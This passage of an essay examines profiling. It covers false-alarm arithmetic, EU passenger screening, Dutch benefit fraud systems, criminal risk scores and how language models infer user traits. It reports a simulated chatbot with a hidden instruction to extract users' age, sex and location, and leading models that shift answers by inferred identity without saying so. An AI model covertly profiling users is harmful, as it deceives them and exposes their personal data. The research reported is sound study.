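Organisations can also test forecasts on groups. A score is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 12 of every 100 people with a 12% score should default. A regulator could demand this test, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found that very few studies of such tools report it. A good result would still not show whether Ana would have repaid.

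### Rare traits and false alarms

When software searches for something rare, it can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is an offender, and a test flags 99% of offenders and clears 99% of everyone else. Among one million people, it flags 99 of the 100 offenders and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only about 1 in 100 of the flagged people is an offender, even though the test is right about 99% of the people it checks.

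The result depends heavily on how common the trait is, as the table shows for the same test.

| People who have the trait | Correctly flagged per million | Wrongly flagged per million | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

This arithmetic applies to any test, including a medical scan or a camera that detects stolen cars. It affects profiling more because police and fraud investigators use profiles to look for rare offenders, while speed cameras detect speeding, which is common. The German search for sleepers after 2001, which found none, was an extreme case.

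Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send the booking data of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries to a national unit. The unit's computers compare the data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and may also check them against criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official must review each match before the unit passes it on.

A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in case C-817/19. The court cited European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 the reviewers cleared at least five of every six people the computers had flagged (CJEU, 2022). That figure combines the two methods. A match with a wanted list can be wrong simply because a traveller shares a name with someone on it, which is a mistake about identity, not character. So the figure shows that automated screening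 produces many false alarms, but not that profiling produces more of them than a search for names.

The judges upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the units may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program picked out a passenger, the official cannot review the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it effectively in court.

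The criteria must also cover circumstances that count in a traveller's favour, and they must not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of ethnicity, religion or similar traits. Units may instead look at how people behave when preparing for a flight and travelling, if experience links that behaviour to serious crime. This comes close to the philosophers' demand for evidence connected with a person's own conduct.

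### Two Dutch systems for finding fraud

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI ("system risk indication") to detect benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It combined data from different public bodies and reported people who seemed likely to be committing it. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

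The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. People could not find out why the system had flagged them, and the court could not check whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, a campaign group that supported the case. The ruling concerned secrecy and missing safeguards, so it includes no figure for how often SyRI was wrong.

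The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, which pushed many families into debt. It scored applications with a self-learning model and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

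In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud, and to the tax authority keeping data it no longer needed on Dutch citizens' second nationalities. In 2018 the tax authority's systems still held such data on about 1.4 million people. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, eleven months after the Dutch government resigned over the scandal.

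Selective checking of this kind can produce results that seem to justify it. In a hypothetical example, 10% of applications contain a mistake, whether or not the applicant is Dutch. If officials check 50% of the non-Dutch applications and 5% of the Dutch ones, they find 50 mistakes per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 5 per 1,000 Dutch ones. A model trained on these results without adjusting for the number of checks would rate non-Dutch applicants as ten times riskier.

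But profiling explains only part of the scandal. Officials used the model to help decide which parents to examine. The ruinous debts came from the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which parents who had failed to prove a small part of their costs often had to repay the entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

### How well anyone can predict a life

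Some critics think profiling fails because individual people's futures are hard to predict with any method. A well-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. Hundreds of researchers received survey data on thousands of American children from birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's job loss. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

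Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. They measured the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A model that used a single feature was usually almost as good.

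Household income (R² of 0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) were much more predictable, probably because both tend to change slowly. Cantrell and colleagues caution that they predicted outcomes six years ahead, while welfare agencies often predict weeks or months ahead and have data on more people. They also did not test newer AI methods. Their results therefore cast more doubt on long-range forecasts than on a one-year credit score.

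More data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some of them could use official records covering about 6 million people, with details of their work, income, family and housing. The best model based on these records found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. Among 1,000 residents, about 150 would have a child, and the model would pick about 175 people, of whom about 96 would have one.

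The Dutch registers record births with very little error after they happen, but a forecast of the same births, made from the same registers, was wrong about nearly half of the people it picked.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to estimate how much of the error was due to chance. The best register model scored 0.59 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. Chance alone would limit any model to between 0.88 and 0.96, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The study dates from 2024, and AI has advanced greatly since then.

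A simple model that used only people's answers about whether and when they wanted children did better than most of the models that researchers built from the full survey. This supports the older argument that organisations should hear from the people they judge, since those people may know things that are missing from the files.

### Risk scores in criminal justice

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, became the best-known disputed risk score. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions with those of untrained people. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses their data, 400 people recruited online each judged 50 of 1,000 case files. Police had rearrested 47% of the defendants within two years, so someone who always predicted no rearrest would have been right 53% of the time. *From Arraignment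 to Resolution* (2026) reports that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, as was a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of earlier convictions.

The untrained people did about as well as COMPAS, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the experiment overstated their ability. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, and judges do not get this feedback. People did considerably worse in later experiments without it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a complicated profile may add little to two simple facts than that anyone can match such a profile.

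In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk. It also found that about 60% of people with that label went on to commit crimes, whether they were Black or white, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both findings can be true. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 600 people in the first group and 300 in the second as risky, and is right about 60% of them in each group. It wrongly labels 240 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 48%, but only 120 of the 700 in the second, or 17%.

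If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise every type of error between them. Perfect forecasts would remove this problem, so it rarely matters for accurate measurements such as a car's speed. Reoffending is also hard to measure, even afterwards. Researchers usually count arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police look and which crimes people report.

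Such problems can last for years. Prison staff in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to assess whether inmates will return to prison, and these assessments inform parole decisions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested the tool on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended and went back to prison within five years. It missed 84% of those who went back. Its overall accuracy was 71.5%, barely higher than the 71% from predicting that nobody would return.

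Singh and Castillo then built 78 better models of similar accuracy. The models all agreed on roughly 70% of the people, but for the other 30% the prediction depended on which model the prison chose. Two equally good speed cameras can also disagree about a car close to the limit, but this affects few drivers, and police often allow a margin before they issue a fine. Singh and Castillo suggest that prisons could similarly give each inmate the lowest score from any of the models. In their test, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not go back to prison, compared with 43% for their basic scoring model. But it missed 31% of those who did go back, compared with 17% for the basic model.

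### Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Courts often rely on a person to correct automated judgments. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by using a COMPAS report in his sentencing. The report rated him a high risk on all three scales, and the company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. It noted that he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the report, and it held that a judge may consider the score but must not let it determine the sentence. It also required future reports to carry written warnings about the tool's limits.

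Loomis could therefore correct the facts but could not examine how the formula used them to calculate his risk score. The warnings do not solve this problem, because a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still does not know whether it is too high or too low for the defendant.

Experiments suggest that reviewers may not notice faulty advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed an AI system's advice as often when the system was not designed to be fair as when it was, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. It also cites a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode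 the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Judges do not always follow the software, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores influenced sentencing less over time. In the randomised trial in Dane County, which found no gain in accuracy, the judge followed the tool in about 70% of cases. Reviewers can fail by accepting a bad score or, like most judges in the study of overrides, by rejecting a good one.

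Review seems to work better when the reviewer can check the result against separate evidence. The officials who rejected most of the air passenger matches could check, for example, whether a traveller was the person on a wanted list. In the Dutch benefits scandal, Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why an application had a high risk score. Ana's loan officer is between these cases, since he can check the date of a phone bill but not whether she will repay.

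### Grave errors without profiling

Two of the worst failures of government software had little or nothing to do with profiling. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported to the benefits agency.

The calculation was wrong for people with irregular work. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and flag her as having hidden income while on benefits. She would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and a royal commission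 condemned the scheme in 2023.

Robodebt compared two records of income and did not assess anyone's character, although Bygrave's example of the pension claim shows that using income can bring a calculation close to profiling. Horizon, the accounting software of Britain's Post Office, was not close to profiling. It reported nonexistent shortfalls in branch accounts. Prosecutors, chiefly the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. Many went to prison or lost their savings, and some killed themselves. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the branch managers had no access to that evidence.

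Recorded facts can therefore be as hard to contest in practice as forecasts, and errors in them can do as much harm. But someone can eventually prove that a recorded fact is wrong. Payslips could show what an Australian claimant had earned, and in 2019 the High Court in London found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of the resulting convictions in 2024. By contrast, if a lender refuses 880 borrowers who would have repaid, no later investigation can identify them.

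A law that applied only to profiling would not have covered the Robodebt or Horizon scandals. Article 22 of the GDPR could cover a scheme like Robodebt if the Working Party was right that the article applies even without profiling. It would not have helped the people accused on the basis of Horizon data, because human prosecutors and judges decided each of their cases.

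## How language models form a picture of their users

Credit scores, fraud models and parole tools exist to evaluate people. Developers train a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text, but it can infer a good deal about the person typing without being told to. These inferences can affect the model's answers or be stored in a note.

### Why predicting text involves the writer

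During training, a language model processes a passage from a book, website or forum and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, so the penalty is small if that probability was high and large if it was low. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

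Suppose that after "We are going to Spain for our summer", British writers continue with "holiday" 90% of the time and "vacation" 10%, while American writers do the reverse. If half the writers are British and the model ignores where they come from, its best guess is 50% for each word, and its average penalty is 0.69. If the writer spelled "colour" the British way earlier, a model that uses this clue can give "holiday" 90%. Using such clues for both groups cuts the average penalty to about 0.33.

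Training reinforces any internal pattern that separates British from American text, even if nobody has labelled the writer as British, because the pattern improves prediction. The same applies to age, education, occupation and politics, wherever they affect what people write. The result is a statistical generalisation, like the one behind Ana's 12% risk of default.

### Guessing traits from ordinary text

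*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration that language models' ability to infer personal traits from text can expose strangers. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, read each profile and recorded what they could establish about eight traits. They then asked nine language models to infer the same traits from the comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first answer was right in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three was right in 95.2%. Its first answers were about 98% accurate for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age and 62.5% for income.

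In one example from the paper, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues only had to write an instruction, whereas the researchers who studied Facebook Likes had to train a model. The language models did the profiling about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than people could. Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests, Anthropic's 2.8%, and Meta's none.

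The correct answers in this test came from human readers, not from the Reddit users themselves. The test also included only the 1,066 labels the readers were fairly certain of, or about two of the eight traits per person. The 85.5% therefore means GPT-4 came close to attentive human readers on traits that had left visible clues. How well it would have guessed the other six traits is unknown.

Deleting explicit details gave limited protection. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, dates, organisations and similar details, but GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time because regional slang and other indirect clues remained. They also simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its users' location, age and sex. The chatbot was right 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these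 facts.

Later researchers checked such guesses against what people reported about themselves. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models with web access only the X usernames of 1,384 survey participants. The models looked up the accounts and guessed each owner's age group, gender, social class and politics. Both got more than half of the answers right for every trait, except that one model fell short on politics. On class, the researchers merged three middle categories into one, so a program that always answered "middle class" might also have scored well.

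In a smaller test with invented accounts, the models made guesses even about accounts that X had suspended, which showed only a name and a picture. They judged gender about as accurately for these as for active accounts, which suggests that they relied mainly on names. Models can also use clues from sources other than the person. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer traits such as education and party preference from the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians.

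Chatbot conversations are a richer source, because people use them for work, health and family matters over many months. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also answered a survey about themselves. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. After the researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, for instance as a mother or a 25-year-old, 1,057 users had enough text left to analyse. The researchers then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to infer three traits from the remaining messages.

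The scores in the table reflect both how many members of each group the model found and how many of its identifications were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Trait | Always giving the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the correct country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages. It inferred country partly from language, since Portuguese identified the Brazilians. For age, the language model was barely more accurate than the conventional classifier.

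The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. When explaining its guesses, it often treated technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. These explanations may not describe how it actually reached its guesses, but they fit its errors. The model could easily guess that a fifty-year-old woman in Lahore who asks expert questions about Linux is a young American man.

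Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. The conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. A chatbot provider's records are therefore about as revealing as a search company's.

Newer models are more capable than all of those in these studies and can probably extract more from the same text, unless their makers have trained them to refuse.

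### What a model holds internally

In all of these studies, someone instructed the software to guess people's traits. Nobody gives that instruction in an ordinary conversation, so researchers have looked inside models to see whether they represent the user's traits anyway. Before producing each word, a model converts the conversation into lists of numbers called activations. In a fairly small model, each list may have 4,096 numbers.

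A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from many conversations in which they know a fact about the user, such as level of education, and the probe learns a weight for each activation. To classify a new conversation, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. For example, if three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, and their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a positive sum indicates a university education, the probe classifies this user as university-educated.

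A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by shifting the activations in the direction that represents a trait, a technique called steering, and checking whether the model's answers change.

In 2024 a research team trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to detect its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The team described the representations they found as approximate. They also built a chatbot dashboard where users could see and change the model's estimates, which altered how the chatbot responded.

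A probe trained on people's real traits may miss what a model assumes about them, because a model can treat a woman as a man. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore used the model's own assumptions as the target. They gave three open models a mixture of real conversations and test prompts, followed by multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, continent, income, politics and emotional state.

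They then asked a second copy of each model the same questions. Instead of the conversation, this copy received only a summary of 128 numbers computed from the first copy's activations. The researchers trained the steps that compute and insert this summary until the second copy's answers came close to the first's. Since the second copy had no other information about the conversation, the summary had to contain what the first copy had assumed about the user.

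The 128-number summary preserved nearly everything about the user that probes could find in the full 4,096 numbers. The researchers could also edit the model's assumptions about the user by changing the summary. When they shifted it in Llama 3.1 from one value of a trait to another, such as from male to female, 78% of the model's answers about that trait flipped, compared with 13% after a random change of the same size. The edits affected ordinary requests too, and could change the main character of a story or the film the model recommended even when the wording of the request stayed the same. Editing the model's estimate of the user's intentions changed how often it refused requests. However, the edits were imprecise, and on average 37% of the answers about other traits also flipped.

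The summaries differed little from one user to the next. Their average, a sort of default user, was a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and harmless intentions. Only the estimate of harmless intentions was confident, and Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably shaped the other estimates.

They also tested probes trained with planted clues to the user's identity, as in a 2025 study by Vera Neplenbroek and others. These probes scored up to 0.99 on messages with similar clues but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. This casts some doubt on the 2024 dashboard, which also relied on artificial clues. But the comparison favours the probes trained on natural conversations, because the "correct" answers for those conversations were the model's replies to the same questions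 the researchers had used in training.

The multiple-choice questions also had no "unknown" option, so a model with no clue to the user's income still had to divide its probabilities between low, middle and high. The method measures what a model would assume if asked. The steering results are better evidence that such assumptions can influence answers when nobody asks about them, although the researchers had artificially strengthened or weakened the assumptions.

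### Notes that outlast the conversation

Activations exist only while the model is processing text. The model computes new ones for each conversation, so it starts without its earlier picture of the user unless the service has stored information from previous conversations.

Chatbot memory is one way language models form a picture of their users. In ChatGPT, the model can write a short note about the user and pass it to a tool called "bio", which saves it for later conversations. Users can ask for a note, but the model also writes notes without being asked when a message contains something that might be useful again. Users can read, change and delete the notes.

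In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes. Eighty ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe, had obtained their data through their GDPR right of access and donated it, and 65 of them had notes in their records. The researchers searched the message that triggered each note for terms such as "remember" or "save" and found a request in only 84 cases (4%). The system created the other 96% without being asked, although the search could have missed a few requests phrased in unusual words.

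The researchers then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, label the notes using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. Of the participants, 54% had at least one sensitive note. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless the user asked. These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 notes, they agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time and with each other 88% of the time.

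GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, and human checkers agreed with this label 93% of the time. Some of these notes are intimate, such as one recording that a user fears failing in major career decisions. But the label covers any reference to a person's mental states, and 73% of the psychological notes recorded a desire, a category that includes everyday preferences and goals. About half of the notes therefore mention something a user wants, feels or believes, which is much less than a psychological assessment.

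Most notes also stayed close to what the user had said. GPT-4o rated how well the user's earlier messages and notes supported each one.

| Rating | Share of notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Someone asks for help with a job interview, and the note records that they are preparing for one |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Someone asks for cheap meals that give more energy, and the note records a wish to improve energy through diet |
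| Weakly supported | 5% | Someone asks for bands like Nirvana, and the note records that they like Nirvana |
| Unsupported | 4% | The note contains a name that may have come from an uploaded file, which GPT-4o did not receive |

By this measure, about a fifth of the notes contained an inference, usually a modest one. Dash and colleagues also give a higher figure, 84%, for notes grounded directly in the user's text. The ratings are more reliable, because the 84% comes from counting shared words across a person's whole history, and a long history will contain most of the common words.

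The notes contained only part of what the conversations could reveal. When the researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to every message, the share of notes with sensitive information rose from 28% to as much as 35%. The same team built a tool that rewords questions to reveal less about the person asking, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. In a test on 36 messages, nearly all the reworded versions revealed less about the user, and the answers stayed similar. Rewording removes only the explicit statement, and the experiments with anonymised text suggest that a model might still guess who is asking and why.

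The participants were paid volunteers, and 72.5% of them were men, so the percentages may not hold for ChatGPT's users in general. The percentages also come from one version of one company's feature, which Dash and colleagues caution may change.

### Whether the picture changes the answers

The edited models gave different answers because researchers had altered their activations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether clues in an ordinary-looking conversation have a similar effect. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained indirect clues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, youth slang or a question about playground games, while the other had neutral remarks. Neither stated the trait,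 and both ended with a request for five films.

The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five open models. They measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed, and whether more of the films were associated with the group. The clues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Clues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models. Clues that the user was white had no significant effect on any model, and clues that the user was an adult had no significant effect on three.

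The neutral recommendations may already have resembled those for white users, which could explain the null result. That would fit the default European user that Holmov and colleagues found, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

The size of the change could depend on a second trait. In Llama 3, clues that the user was Black instead of white raised the share of films associated with the user's race by 26 percentage points when other clues suggested a woman, but by only 10 points when they suggested a man. In a list of five, that is about 1.3 more films in the first case and half a film more in the second. Across the models, clues to two traits changed the recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

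Yan and colleagues then compared the activations in each pair of conversations. The more the activations differed, the more the recommendations tended to differ. For clues that the user was Black, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across models and measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was much weaker for clues that the user was white, which had barely changed the recommendations.

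In three of the models, the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with a clue while the model was answering. For some models and traits, this suppressed the clue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. But they could not always remove the influence of one trait without disturbing another. The experiment therefore links the clue to the internal representation and the answer, at least in small models and for conversations that another model wrote.

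An answer that changes with the user is not always worse. Someone who seems to be a child should probably get different film recommendations, and someone who mentions Kwanzaa has revealed an interest as well as a hint of identity. The experiment cannot show whether the model responded to the interest or made an assumption about the person. This distinction matters more when the subject is important. Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which dialect alone led language models to propose harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and to assign people less prestigious jobs. Those models were judging people, whereas a chatbot usually advises the person it is talking to, but its advice can also vary with such assumptions.

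The experiments on films and on steering used small open models, while the most widely used chatbots run on much larger ones. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, which found that leading models also change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it. If Ana asked a chatbot how to finance a car and her wording suggested a low income, it might leave out options that it would give somebody else. She would have no other answer to compare hers with.

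## Whether modelling a user is profiling

Ana's bank profiled her to estimate how likely she was to default. A chatbot company may not set out to estimate anything about its users, but its software still forms a user model, which is any representation of a user's traits that the service holds, either inside the language model or in writing. Whether this counts as profiling depends on the definition in Article 4(4) of the GDPR.

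Suppose a woman called Nadia uses the free version of a chatbot in Vienna. In one evening she mentions that she has lost her job, asks for Ramadan recipes, and wants help with a letter asking her bank for a loan. Two of the definition's three elements are clearly met, because the processing is automated and her messages are personal data that the company can tie to her account. The messages concern her economic situation, which Article 4(4) lists, and probably her religion, which Article 9 protects. Under the EU court's ruling on pharmacy orders, Article 9 would probably apply even if she wanted the recipes for a guest.

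The remaining element is the aim of evaluating her, which depends on what happens to the messages. The table also shows whether a significant decision under Article 22 follows and whether Annex III of the AI Act applies.

| Layer | Aim to evaluate Nadia? | Significant decision? | Annex III? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents her traits while it answers | Disputed | Rarely | No |
| The service stores notes for later conversations | Probably | Rarely | No |
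| A classifier estimates her age or detects distress | Yes | Rarely for age, possibly for distress | Not if it works from text and usage |
| The company chooses adverts from her chats | Yes with past chats, disputed with the current one | Rarely, but a loan advert might qualify | Only for targeted job adverts |
| A lender or employer has a chatbot assess her | Yes | Usually | Yes |

### Does a by-product of prediction have an aim?

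Article 4(4) covers the use of personal data "to evaluate" someone, which suggests a purpose, so a passing representation may fall outside the definition. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), ChatGPT responds by reading a request and predicting the words most likely to appear next. If the model picks up signs that Nadia is short of money, it resembles a librarian who chooses an easier book after hearing a small child's question. Few people would say that the librarian had evaluated the child. The model gives Nadia no score, and its representation disappears once it has answered.

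This reading also keeps the definition from becoming too broad. Translation programs and spam filters probably pick up some information about the writer too, because it improves prediction. If that were enough to count as profiling, the term would cover nearly all software that processes text. Solove finds the same fault in the category of sensitive data.

The opposing argument is that a neural network has no legal purposes, so the aim that matters belongs to the organisation that decides what to do with the data, and companies build and sell chatbots as personal services. OpenAI's policy lists personalising the user's experience as a purpose in its own right and gives suggesting topics of interest as an example. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes personal information, shared with the user's permission, as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction". Meta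 told the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use data, that its AI would deliver more useful and personalised experiences, according to the EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026). Article 4(4) lists both personal preferences and interests.

The way companies train their models strengthens this argument. Before releasing a model, they train it further to give answers that people find helpful and to refuse people who seem to intend harm. Holmov and colleagues found that altering a model's estimate of the user's intentions changed how often it refused requests. A company that trains a model to distinguish a worried parent from a would-be poisoner wants it to judge the person asking, even if the judgment lasts only a moment.

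One way to tell whether a service aims to evaluate its users is to imagine it without any information about their traits. A translation program would still work, perhaps a little less well, so modelling those traits is a by-product. An assistant sold on how well it knows its user would lose the feature customers chose it for, so evaluating them is part of its aim. An ordinary chatbot falls in between, because much of its help depends only on the question, but good advice about a loan also depends on the user's circumstances.

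In its Facebook ruling, the EU court held that a company's aim is irrelevant under Article 9, which covers data "revealing" a sensitive fact. That does not settle whether modelling a user is profiling, because Article 4(4) requires a use of data "to evaluate" a person. But the court tends to read data protection terms broadly, so a company could not safely rely on this difference in wording.

Whether a chatbot's temporary representation of a user counts as profiling may matter less under the GDPR than under the Digital Services Act. The GDPR applies to Nadia's messages whether or not the company profiles her, and a chatbot that suggests cheaper recipes makes no significant decision about her. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, however, requires very large online search engines to offer a profiling-free version of any recommendation system. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring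 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as such a search engine on 31 August 2026 and that its new duties fall due by the end of December.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as recommendations. If they did, and if every passing representation of a user were profiling, OpenAI could hardly comply, because a language model cannot answer a message without processing the clues in it. A court would therefore have good reason to exclude representations that merely accompany an answer, but include those that a company deliberately uses to select content for a particular person.

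### Notes for later conversations

Suppose the service stores two notes about Nadia, "lost her job" and "observes Ramadan". She stated the first. The service inferred the second from the recipes, and it's wrong if they were for a guest. About a fifth of the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues examined contained an inference.

Even a note that only repeats what a user typed can form part of a profile, as a driver's past offences do in the Working Party's speeding example. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models*, a report for the Council of Europe, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) explain that memory features keep a user's history to personalise responses, and that keeping it can also support product development. A company's aim to evaluate users is therefore much easier to show when it stores notes than when its model forms a temporary representation of them.

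Google asks for consent to use Memory in its Gemini chatbot, but relies on legitimate interests for some other customisation based on past conversations (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). For personalisation other than advertising, OpenAI relies on its contract with the user, legitimate interests or legal obligations. None of OpenAI's grounds is enough on its own for special category data, which also needs an Article 9 exception, most obviously explicit consent. The note about Ramadan would need such an exception whether or not writing it is profiling.

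A note rarely leads directly to a significant decision, but it can have consequences. If the chatbot helps Nadia with a second loan application months later, it might mention her unemployment, which she would have left out. The bank would then learn of it because the service had kept a note of it. Google warned users in its launch announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, that they might encounter "over-personalization".

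### Age prediction and distress alerts

An age classifier is the clearest case of profiling within the chatbot service itself, because its only purpose is to estimate something about the user. OpenAI began using one on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, also lists the general topics users discuss.

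If the system predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT shows no adverts and reduces graphic violence, sexual and romantic role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it is unsure of someone's age. Suppose it required 90% confidence before treating someone as an adult. Of 1,000 accounts rated 85% likely to belong to adults, about 850 would belong to adults if the estimates are sound, and all of them would be restricted. OpenAI accepts such mistakes because it considers treating a teenager as an adult worse.

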